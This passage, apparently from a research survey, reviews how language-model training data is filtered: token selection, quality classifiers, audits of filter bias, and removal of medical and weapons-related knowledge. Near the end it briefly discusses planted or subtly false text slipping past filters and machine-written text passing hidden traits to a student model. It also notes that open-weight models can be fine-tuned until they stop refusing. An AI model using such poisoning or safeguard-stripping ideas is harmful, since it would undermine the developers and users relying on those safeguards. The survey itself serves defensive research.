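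TruthfulQA is the closest these experiments come to testing discernment, and the results are mixed. On the 3-billion LLaMA model, every training method raised the score, from 39.4 to 44.0 with all tokens, 44.4 with a frozen reference and 47.4 with ssToken. On the 7-billion Qwen model, every method lowered it, from 56.3 to 50.5 with all tokens, 46.5 with a frozen reference and 50.8 with ssToken. The scores measure the student's answers after training, not whether false statements in the training data passed the filter.

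### Training on what the student finds hard

*ESLM* applies selection to pretraining and uses neither a reference nor a history model. At each step, the first few layers of the student make a quick prediction for every sequence in a batch. The method averages the loss or the entropy over each sequence and drops the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$. The full student then processes the remaining sequences, and the loss counts only those tokens with

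$$S_{\theta}(x_i)\ \ge\ \tau_{\alpha}$$

where $S_\theta$ is the student's own loss or entropy and $\tau_\alpha$ is the cut-off that excludes the lowest share $\alpha$ of tokens. With $\alpha=0.1$, the student trains on 90 per cent of the tokens in 90 per cent of the sequences, about 81 per cent of the text. The entropy version keeps uncertain positions, whereas Lin and colleagues dropped them.

The loss version minimises the average loss over the hardest tokens. This resembles the worst-case training that Wei and colleagues described for excess loss, but it has no reference model to discount unpredictable tokens.

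The experiments trained GPT-2 models on a six-billion-token collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Both versions of the method were compared with a frozen reference, using equal computation, at three model sizes (124, 350 and 774 million parameters) and on two mixtures of this text. Their average scores across nine tests were 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than with the frozen reference in five of the six comparisons, and 0.2 and 0.4 points lower in the other.

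The paper reports standard errors for the choice of test questions, but not for repeated training runs. At the smallest size, those errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in each average, which is similar to the margins between the models. The uncertainty in those margins may be smaller, because the models answered the same questions. The frozen reference was also the ordinary checkpoint described earlier, not one trained on curated text.

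The savings in computation are clearer. To reach a set loss with the smallest model, the loss version needed 16 per cent less computation than ordinary training, while the frozen-reference method needed 12 per cent more. Most of the loss version's saving came from dropping whole sequences, which saved 15 per cent by itself, while selecting tokens alone saved 2 per cent. But the loss version took longer to run, 9.9 hours against 5.3 for ordinary training, because current hardware handles irregular selections poorly. The frozen-reference method took 17.9 hours.

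In another experiment, a student with 774 million parameters learned both from the text and by imitating a teacher with 124 million, with equal weight on each and only on tokens the student found hard. It averaged 43.1 on the nine tests. An ordinarily trained model of the teacher's size scored 38.5, so the student wasn't limited to the teacher's level. But an ordinary model of the student's own size scored 43.8 with about the same computation, so the weak teacher may have lowered the student's score slightly.

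### Hard text and noise

A high loss can mean that the student has something to learn, or that the token is wrong. *ESLM* tests how its method copes with wrong tokens by replacing 5 or 10 per cent of the target tokens with random ones. The method still reached its target loss with 5.4 and 5.8 per cent less computation than ordinary training. The paper takes this as evidence that selection reduces the effect of the corrupted tokens.

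That explanation is doubtful for the loss version, because random tokens nearly always have a high loss and the rule keeps almost all of them. If it drops the 10 per cent of tokens with the lowest loss, corrupted tokens rise from 5 per cent of the training signal to about 5.6 per cent. The saving more likely comes from skipping easy text. Entropy doesn't depend on the target token, so the entropy version should keep corrupted and correct tokens at about the same rate.

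Selecting by the student's loss can also limit what it learns from correct text. In the one-context model, if the true token follows 90 per cent of the time and the rule drops tokens with a loss below 0.2, the student stops training on the true token once it gives that token a probability above 82 per cent. It still trains on the wrong alternative, which lowers the true token's probability again and keeps it below the corpus frequency. The problem is probably mild at the settings in the paper, because a rule that drops only the easiest tenth of tokens usually has a much lower cut-off.

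Neither Pang and colleagues nor *ssToken* nor *ESLM* tested planted or subtly false text. Random tokens are a poor substitute because they usually make no sense in context. A wrong date in a fluent sentence can have the same loss as a correct date the student hasn't learned yet, and in that case filtering by the student's own loss can't tell them apart.

### Newer sources of judgement

*ReMiT* (2026) takes a version of the same model that has already gone through reinforcement learning and uses it as the reference for an earlier stage of training. The scheme is iterative, and it gives tokens different weights instead of keeping or dropping them. A developer who has already trained that version doesn't need a separate reference model. The version may also have learned something the text alone didn't teach, for example if the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, whereas a history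 model has no such source.

*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) argues that selecting tokens by changes in loss assumes the curated data behind the method are free of noise, which is rarely true in fine-tuning. It instead scores tokens on three measures that don't rely on a reference's losses, including attention and relevance. Tokens in a false sentence can still score well on relevance.

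*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* estimates how much a training step on each token would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. Mindermann and colleagues derived excess loss from a similar question, but this method uses the direction of the parameter update instead of a second model's loss. It selects parts of the prompt as well as the response, and ranks each again whenever the selection from the other changes. Compared with selecting from the two independently, this raised the score on MATH by 0.34 points when it kept 90 per cent of both, and by 1.66 points when it kept half. Although the rankings change, the underlying scores still come from a single early checkpoint.

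None of these methods scores text with several independently trained references at once. Pang and colleagues tried two references, but in separate runs, so they could not use disagreement between the references to find text that only one had learned to accept.

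## Filters for whole documents and images: tests and audits

Most pipelines filter whole documents, or images with their captions, using a model much smaller and weaker than the student. If the filter's ability limited the student's, a more capable model should make a better filter. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2023 and have usually found that other properties of the filter matter more than its ability.

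### Accurate models that filter badly

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, studied filters for training CLIP models, which learn to match pictures to captions. Developers can use a trained CLIP model as a filter by scoring how well each web picture fits its caption and dropping the pairs with low scores. Fang and colleagues filtered the same pool of 128 million pairs with a range of CLIP models, trained a student on each selection, and tested the filters and students on ImageNet. The filter's accuracy did not predict the student's. One model was 30 per cent worse on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP but was just as good a filter.

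The filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million image-caption pairs, starting with a curated collection and gradually replacing it with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own accuracy fell steadily as the unfiltered share grew, but even a small share made their selections only slightly better than no filtering. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on mismatched captions learns to give them good scores, so it can still name objects well but no longer separates good pairs from bad ones.

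Fang and colleagues' best filter used the smallest of the three standard CLIP designs. They trained it on 357 million image-text pairs with captions that people had checked, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two captioned collections. They used it to keep the top 15 per cent of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. A larger student trained on this selection scored 81.4 per cent on ImageNet, against 79.2 for the same design trained on the best earlier selection from that pool. An even larger student, trained on a selection from a bigger pool, reached 84.4. Fang and colleagues report that students outperformed their filters and conclude that the filters were not distilling their own abilities into the students. Changing the filter's size helped only a little.

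Some of the ImageNet gain came from steering the selection towards the test. In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning the filter raised the student's ImageNet score from 62.4 to 67.8, but raised its average on 38 tests only from 55.0 to 56.0.

The study also examines whether curated data are more useful for training the filter or the student, a question that the mathematics experiments of Lin and colleagues left open. One student trained on the 357 million checked pairs and on web pairs selected by OpenAI's model, and scored 70.6 on ImageNet. Another trained only on web pairs, selected by a filter that was trained on the checked pairs without further fine-tuning, and scored 72.9. The checked collection is private, so *Filter Like You Test* (2025) used public data in its attempt to reproduce the filter.

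### A small reference for larger students

For text, early evidence favoured large reference models. *When Less is More* compared references of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The best student trained on data selected by the largest reference had a perplexity 2.2 per cent lower than the best student trained on data selected by the smallest.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, asked whether a small reference could still help. They trained one with 125 million parameters on a random part of a corpus, ranked the remaining documents by its perplexity and trained students 8 and 24 times larger on half of them. They used two corpora, the Pile, which combines 22 kinds of text, and Dolma, which is mostly web pages. The scores are averages over 33 question-answering tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0:

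| Corpus and half kept | Student's parameters | No pruning | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, highest perplexity | 1 billion | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Pile, highest perplexity | 3 billion | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma, middle perplexity | 1 billion | 13.84 | 15.35 |
| Dolma, middle perplexity | 3 billion | 19.20 | 19.79 |

Pruning helped in all four cases, and the larger student trained on the Pile needed 1.45 times fewer steps to match its baseline. The experiment shows that a small reference can be useful, but it didn't test whether a larger one would be better, because all the references were the same size.

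Ankner and colleagues ranked text from the Pile by how well a reference model predicted it, trained 1-billion-parameter students on different parts of the ranking, and compared their test scores. The best half to train on was the text that the reference predicted worst. The reference supplied only the ranking, and the researchers used the students' scores to decide which end to keep. A student trained on text chosen this way therefore benefits from information that the reference doesn't have.

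### A word-counting filter

*DataComp-LM* compared filters on the same pool of web text, using a student with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| How the filter scores documents | Student's score |
|---|---|
| No model, only rules and removal of duplicates | 27.5 |
| How likely other pages are to link to the document | 26.1 |
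| Whether other documents have similar content | 27.1 |
| A linear classifier on a neural network's representation of the text | 27.2 |
| A language model's answer when asked if the document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under a model with 154 million parameters | 29.0 |
| The same model's average confidence in its likeliest words | 29.2 |
| fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs | 30.2 |

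The winning classifier cannot write a sentence or answer a question, yet a 7-billion-parameter student trained mostly on text the classifier selected scored 64 per cent on MMLU. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a student cannot become more capable than the model that filters its data, at least for filters that choose whole documents. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because the researchers could not adequately test how much results vary between runs.

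The choice of good text used as examples to train the classifier mattered more than the type of filter. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 41.0 when the examples were a mixture of instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It scored 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia, and 37.5 when they were a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages similar to the one used for GPT-3. People's judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text.

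*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) confirmed that a more accurate classifier need not be a better filter. Its method ranks a sample of documents by similarity to practice questions from benchmarks, then trains a classifier to predict which documents belong in the top tenth. A fastText classifier had an accuracy of 75.4 per cent, and a language model with 302 million parameters had an accuracy of 82.4 per cent. The student trained on the fastText classifier's selection scored 62.2, while the student trained on the language model's selection scored 61.6. Rathi and Radford likewise found that even poor classifiers could make good filters when the aim was to remove a subject.

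### Why a weak filter can be enough

A filter that keeps one document in ten makes a yes-or-no decision about each, which carries less than half a bit of information on average. A 1,000-token document on which the student's average loss is 2.5 nats per token contains about 3,600 bits that the student could not predict. Much of that is incidental wording, but any facts and arguments in it come from the document's author. The filter only has to rank the document above worse ones, which it can do from surface features without following the argument.

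Many classification errors also do little harm. Two documents close to the cut-off are probably about equally useful, so swapping them hardly affects the student, although it lowers the classifier's accuracy as much as mistaking spam for a textbook. Consistent biases in the filter are more serious because their effects add up over billions of documents. For example, fine-tuning a filter on ImageNet raised the student's ImageNet score.

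Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what a quality classifier's score measures. If $p_{HQ}(x)$ and $p_{LQ}(x)$ are the probabilities of document $x$ in the high-quality set that the classifier learned from and in ordinary web text, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers from each gives the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}$$

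The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and, like excess loss, reflects a contrast between two sources. A document twice as probable in the high-quality set as on the web gets a score of 0.67, whether it is common or rare in that set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained students with 350 million parameters on web text that a classifier had selected with increasing strictness, using several high-quality sets in turn. As the filter became stricter, scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose. But for most of the sets, the students' loss on the high-quality set itself fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, the strictest filters left students worse at predicting that set than a student trained on unfiltered text. The classifier favours the part of the high-quality set that is least like ordinary web pages, and that part happened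 to resemble the tests most closely. Training on the selected web text could even beat training on the high-quality set directly.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier's quality score is close to a measure of similarity in style or subject. Such a filter can help a student by removing junk and still be useless for judging truth, because a false claim in textbook prose would have much the same ratio as a true one.

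### How the best filter changes with compute

Within a moderate range of compute, the same datasets tend to score best at every student size. In *DataComp-LM*, ten datasets' scores with a 7-billion-parameter student correlated at 0.84 with their scores at 400 million parameters and at 0.98 with those at about 3 billion. Stricter filtering also helped the largest students, which scored 41.0 when trained on the top 10 per cent of documents, 39.8 on the top 15 per cent and 38.7 on the top 20 per cent.

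Over a wider range, larger budgets favour looser filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* trained over 500 models and found that keeping the top 3 per cent of the text was best at $10^{20}$ operations, rising to about 30 per cent at $10^{23}$, a budget beyond its largest runs. Linear interpolation between these points on logarithmic scales gives a best share near 12 per cent at the budget where *DataComp-LM* found 10 to 15 per cent best, so the two results are compatible. On Dolma, Ankner and colleagues similarly found that training the smaller student five times longer reduced the gain from pruning from 1.51 points to 0.84, but on the Pile the gain barely changed.

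*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, mentioned at the start, gives the extreme case of this trend, in which unfiltered text eventually wins. Students could repeat a fixed pool of 670 million tokens many times, and the five filters kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. Unfiltered text won only for students with at least 330 million parameters. A 15-million-parameter student trained on it showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter student, perhaps because such text still shows which words occur together.

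Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. For a 1-billion-parameter student, unfiltered text did better than text filtered by a standard set of rules after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, but a pool of 10 billion took about ten passes. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token pool, it would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations for unfiltered text to do better, about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. With less compute than that, filtering should still help. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset could beat a single pass through one ten times larger. This is consistent with the small-pool experiments, where the student could also repeat the unfiltered text.

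These results suggest that a filter limits a very capable student mainly by removing useful text. They don't show that such a student can tell when text is false. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* predicts that a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often. As evidence that such text is rare, the paper reports a test in which a language model judged web documents matched to exam questions in four subjects. In three subjects, documents supporting the right answer were 12 to 16 times as common as those refuting it, and in the fourth the language model found none refuting it.

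### What filters remove

Auditors examine the text a filter rejects to find losses that would not show up in average test scores, such as the removal of most writing by a particular group or on a particular subject.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a widely used web corpus, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4's makers had dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist. The list was meant to catch obscene and offensive pages, but it also removed medical and legal text and discussions of same-sex marriage. The researchers estimated that it removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6 per cent of those in White-aligned English. At those rates, the blocklist cuts the ratio of African American to White-aligned English documents in the corpus by nearly 40 per cent.

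A learned filter can have similar biases without a list of words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its description and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. They also found that its scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources. Such a filter resembles the one in the earlier odds calculation whose blind spot left the ratio of sound to unsound text unchanged.

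*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, rebuilt the fastText filter from *DataComp-LM* and found that it gave low scores to some ordinary news writing. This is probably because the filter's examples of good text were mostly questions and answers, so it learned to give other formats low scores. The same kind of classifier accepted most of the generated nonsense in the Iocaine test described earlier, so a document's format may affect its score more than whether it makes sense.

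Quality filters also differ in which documents they rank highly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared the *DataComp-LM* classifier with two versions of its own method, one aimed at ten standard benchmarks and the other at 39 different ones. Only 19 per cent of the documents in each filter's top tenth were also in the top tenth of both others, compared with about 1 per cent expected from independent choices. Rank correlations between pairs of filters ranged from 0.44 to 0.71.

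### From removed text to the student's behaviour

An audit can establish what evidence is missing from the student's corpus. If a filter removes every document containing a fact, a student trained from scratch on the remainder can't learn that fact by reading it. Partial removal is harder to interpret, because the student may need only a few of the remaining documents to learn the fact, or may learn it from another source.

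In the comparison of three filters, the overlap between two filters' top documents was a poor guide to how similarly their students performed. The *DataComp-LM* classifier and the version of the benchmark method aimed at 39 benchmarks shared only 32 per cent of their top documents, yet their students scored almost the same on both those 39 and the ten standard benchmarks. The two versions of the benchmark method shared 47 per cent, but the student from the version aimed at the ten standard benchmarks scored highest on those ten and about two points below the other two students on the 39.

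Ankner and colleagues' results show that an audit can reveal how pruning changes the mix of training data, but not how that change affects the student. Pruning the Pile cut the shares of GitHub, arXiv and a medical archive to a third or less of their original values, while the shares of its two general web collections nearly doubled. This suggests that the students would become worse at technical work, but the test scores are only weak evidence that they did. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell for both students trained on the pruned Pile, from 4.88 to 2.91 for the larger one. However, they also fell on Dolma, where pruning changed the mix less, and all the scores were low. The researchers leave the effect on tasks related to the pruned subjects to future work.

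To find out how filtering affects how well a student predicts rejected text, researchers need to compare its loss on that text with the loss of a student trained without the filter. Ankner and colleagues came close by testing both kinds of student on held-out text from the original corpora. Pruning raised the 1-billion-parameter student's perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma, though the student answered more questions correctly. As with the unselected tokens of Lin and colleagues, nobody separated sound text from false text among what the filter rejected. The student may therefore have become worse at predicting junk, which would be desirable, or at predicting good technical writing.

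## Removing a subject with an imperfect classifier, and what the student can still recognise

A quality filter changes the whole mix of a corpus, so it is hard to trace a change in the student to particular text that the filter removed. A filter that removes a single subject is easier to study, because researchers can test the student on that subject and on neighbouring ones. Unlike a quality filter, it is meant to keep the student ignorant of the subject, so missing a relevant passage usually does more harm than removing a harmless one.

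### Removing medicine from the training data

Rathi and Radford trained students of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, after filtering out medical content. They derived their classifier's labels from the sparse-autoencoder features described at the start, taken from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One Claude model described each feature, and another used the descriptions to pick out the medical features.

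Labelling the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained the small classifier. It has 224 million parameters and combines a language model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because "virus", for example, can belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words on either side. Half of the two models' training text was biomedical research. The classifier's F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model. The classifier still disagreed with the labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and the labels also contain mistakes.

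Rathi and Radford measured how much medicine the students had failed to learn by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need about 7,000 times less than the largest student when they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, but only about 30 times less when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger students.

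These ratios can be converted to model sizes if computation grows with the square of model size, as it does when developers increase the training text in proportion. With token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter student then predicted medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. The 22-million-parameter model would be smaller than any student in the main experiments, so the figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation.

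The largest filtered students also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on other subjects hardly changed, except that token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When the students wrote free answers to common health questions, another language model judged the token-filtered students' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. For example, one student's answer to how adults get botulism listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

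Document filtering was less effective even though the document classifier had a higher F1 score, 0.941. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because each measures agreement with a different set of labels. Medical content is spread thinly across the web, and only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and left medical sentences in the documents it kept.

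Among token classifiers that each removed 20 per cent of the text, the more accurate ones were better filters. Accuracy was a poor guide for the quality filters in the previous section, probably because they were judged on how well they recognised documents resembling a set of good examples, which is only a rough sign that a document is useful. A subject filter's accuracy measures something closer to its purpose. However, Rathi and Radford point out that a subject classifier could miss text that may help a student acquire a capability without being about the subject.

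Filtering also made medical knowledge harder to put back. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest students on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had been trained on the medical text and then put through unlearning, a procedure that tries to erase knowledge after training. The student trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, compared with 3 times for token masking and 1.5 times for document filtering.

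### What the classifier's errors cost

Rathi and Radford tested how much the classifier's accuracy matters by flipping some of its decisions at random and training students of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases made less difference.

An invented example shows why small increases in the error rate matter. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 tokens are medical, and the classifier misses 20 of them and wrongly removes 90 of the other 800, an error rate of 11 per cent. If 10 per cent of its decisions are then flipped, 18 of the 180 medical tokens it had caught return to the training data, and it removes 2 of the 20 it had missed. The error rate rises to about 19 per cent, but the number of medical tokens that reach the student rises by 80 per cent, from 20 to 36.

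Random flips let through a little of every medical topic. A real classifier's mistakes are more likely to cluster, for example in a branch of medicine that its labels cover poorly. The student might then learn that branch well and still do badly on a general medical exam, so an average score could hide the filter's failure.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, so that it catches nearly all the medical tokens but also removes many harmless ones. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. With enough scale, the aggressive filters came closer to the goal of a high loss on medical text and a low loss on everything else. Their explanation is that such a filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the rest, and a large student can learn the permitted subjects from what remains. But removing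 more text also made students worse at predicting non-medical text.

Filtering was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40 per cent of the way through training rather than at the beginning.

They also tested whether a classifier trained on poor labels could become more accurate than the classifier that produced them, a small case of weak-to-strong generalization. They trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter language model, used them to label fresh text, and trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the one that had labelled its data when the labels applied to tokens, but it was consistently less accurate when they applied to whole documents.

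Rathi and Radford do not explain this difference. The flexibility of the learner probably isn't the reason, because in both cases they trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. The theory of Lang and colleagues, in which correctly labelled neighbours can make up for wrong labels, may explain it. A medical term appears in many sentences, and if the weak classifier labels it correctly in most of them, those examples can outweigh its mistakes. Whole documents are fewer and less alike, so a wrongly labelled document has fewer close neighbours to correct the error.

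Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on coarse labels, giving every token the label of the sentence or document that contained it. These classifiers were only slightly less accurate than one trained on token labels. They still made effective filters, though their disadvantage grew with the size of the student.

These experiments are weaker evidence about a student more capable than its judge. The classifier had fewer parameters than the largest students, but it learned from labels that Gemma 2 and Claude helped make, and both are far more capable than any of the students. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that such a gap between annotator and student becomes harder to find as models grow. A developer training a model more capable than any existing one would have no stronger annotator.

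They also warn that the trend towards more effective filtering could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. Their results show no such reversal, but their largest student had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge

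Two groups have applied the method to dangerous knowledge, for which medicine was a stand-in. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on the project, argues that a model that never learned how to make a bomb would be little help to a bomb-maker even if it refused nothing.

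The filter combined keyword lists with a trained classifier. According to the University of Oxford, the protection survived 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. *Deep Ignorance* notes that earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Rathi and Radford, describing the same work, put the advantage at about tenfold for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They add that filtering did not protect against someone who supplied the missing information in the prompt, whereas safeguards added after pretraining did. A model that filtering has kept from learning a subject may still be able to reason about it when it reads about it.

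Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced these with documents from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (each ± 0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, chemistry, biology, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy.

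The reduction is real but small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject. The result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much larger model that would score far above chance without the filter.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier could do best on a test set and still fail as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the smaller model. This combination did not reduce hazardous knowledge, and the students' scores on the hazardous questions rose slightly. The smaller model worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test set was misleading because it consisted of answers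 language models had written to exam questions, which may not resemble real web documents.

Chen and colleagues also tried using excess loss to choose which documents to remove, instead of which to keep. They fine-tuned or prompted a model with harmful documents, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This method did worse than the best classifiers on the test set, so they did not train a student with it.

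### Recognising a subject without understanding it

A student that has read almost no medicine might not recognise medical questions, which would be a problem for a developer who wants it to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training a linear classifier on each student's activations to separate medical tokens from others. The classifiers did only slightly worse on students trained on filtered text than on students trained on unfiltered text, and the gap was smaller for larger students.

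They then fine-tuned the largest students to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The results depended on how they had filtered the pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
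| Medical tokens masked | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Nearly as often as health questions |

Rathi and Radford suggest that the student learns to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. It can detect unfamiliar words in a question without understanding medicine. This would also help explain why document filtering did worse. That method left medical sentences scattered through the remaining documents, so medical words were less clearly unfamiliar.

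If unfamiliarity is all the student detects, it should have trouble telling one unfamiliar field from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Students trained with token filtering could tell either field from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were substantially worse at telling the two fields apart. A developer could therefore train such a student to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

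The test of the two fields used only 61-million-parameter students. Small students were the ones that lagged in separating medicine from everything else, so larger students might narrow this gap too. Nobody has published the two-field test with larger students.

Another test by Rathi and Radford bears more directly on the discernment ceiling because it used the students' own losses. They measured each base model's loss on every option in a medical exam question and counted the option with the lowest loss as its choice, rather than asking it for an answer. The filtered students again scored around chance. They could recognise that a question was medical, but their losses did not indicate which answer was true.

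This shows that recognising a subject and judging claims within it are separate abilities, and that a student can largely keep the first while losing the second. It doesn't show that a student inherits its filter's blind spots. The filter removed true and false medical statements alike, so the students lacked the evidence they needed to tell them apart.

### Students that saw less toxic text

In experiments with toxic text, such as insults and threats, filtering made students worse at even recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared students of 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4 after a toxicity classifier had removed documents that scored above various cut-offs. Students trained with the strictest filters wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after every student was fine-tuned on labelled examples. The best student on each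 identification test was trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

The strictest cut-off, which kept 61 per cent of the text, also lowered the average score on unrelated questions by 2.7 per cent. The researchers note that the smaller amount of training data alone may explain this drop. However, a mild filter that kept 95 per cent of the text lowered the average by 0.7 per cent, while the inverse filter kept 92 per cent and raised it by 1.7 per cent. The kind of text removed therefore seems to matter too, although small differences between single training runs are weak evidence.

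In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of filtering it out, so they lost no ordinary text. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan text made up at most 25 per cent of the total. The models identified toxic text better as the share of 4chan rose. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of individual attention heads were also more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. The average difference was only about 0.7 to 1.2 points, but more of the heads reached high accuracy.

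Li and colleagues explain this through the way a network stores concepts. It represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it. A model that has seen little toxic text may likewise represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for unrelated things.

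The clearer representation also made toxicity easier to suppress. Li and colleagues shifted the models' activations away from the toxic direction while the models wrote, a technique called steering. These are the toxicity scores of the resulting text on one set of prompts, where lower is better:

| Pretraining text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
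| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on C4 and 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the C4-only model, and its loss on ordinary web text was almost the same (2.65 against 2.63). Strong steering raised its loss more, to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4-only model. Adding 4chan text helped most when it made up about 10 per cent of the training data.

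Rathi and Radford argue that these findings don't contradict their own. A student trained without medicine has rarely or never seen many medical words, so it can recognise them as unfamiliar. Toxic text is mostly made of words the student has seen in harmless contexts, and recognising it depends on how those words are combined. Their test with two medical fields fits this explanation, because unfamiliarity doesn't help when both fields are equally unfamiliar.

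The explanation remains a hypothesis, since the studies differ in their models, filters and tests. The contrast is also one of degree, because filtered students were slightly worse at recognising medicine too, and the losses in recognising toxicity could be small. When *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed the Pile's most toxic sources, which were books and two large web collections, one at a time, scores for identifying toxicity fell by only 1 to 2 per cent.

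If the explanation is right, removing factual errors should affect the student more like removing toxic text than like removing medical text. A sentence with a wrong date uses the same vocabulary as a correct one, so the student can't reject it for being unfamiliar. It's also unclear whether training on more errors would help, as training on more toxic text did. Abusive posts share a recognisable style, which a model can learn as a category without labels, while a false statement in a textbook style may differ from a true one only in a name or number.

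## Subtle errors and planted text that pass filters

A false statement in fluent prose can get past a reference model that has learned the same misconception as the writer. It can also get through if someone plants it in text on a subject the reference has learned little about. Machine-written text can transfer a trait of the model that wrote it to the student, even if a reader would find nothing false or strange in the text. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but rarely with a reference-model filter in place, so much of their relevance to filtering is inferred.

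### Mistakes that language models share

A reference can catch an honest mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

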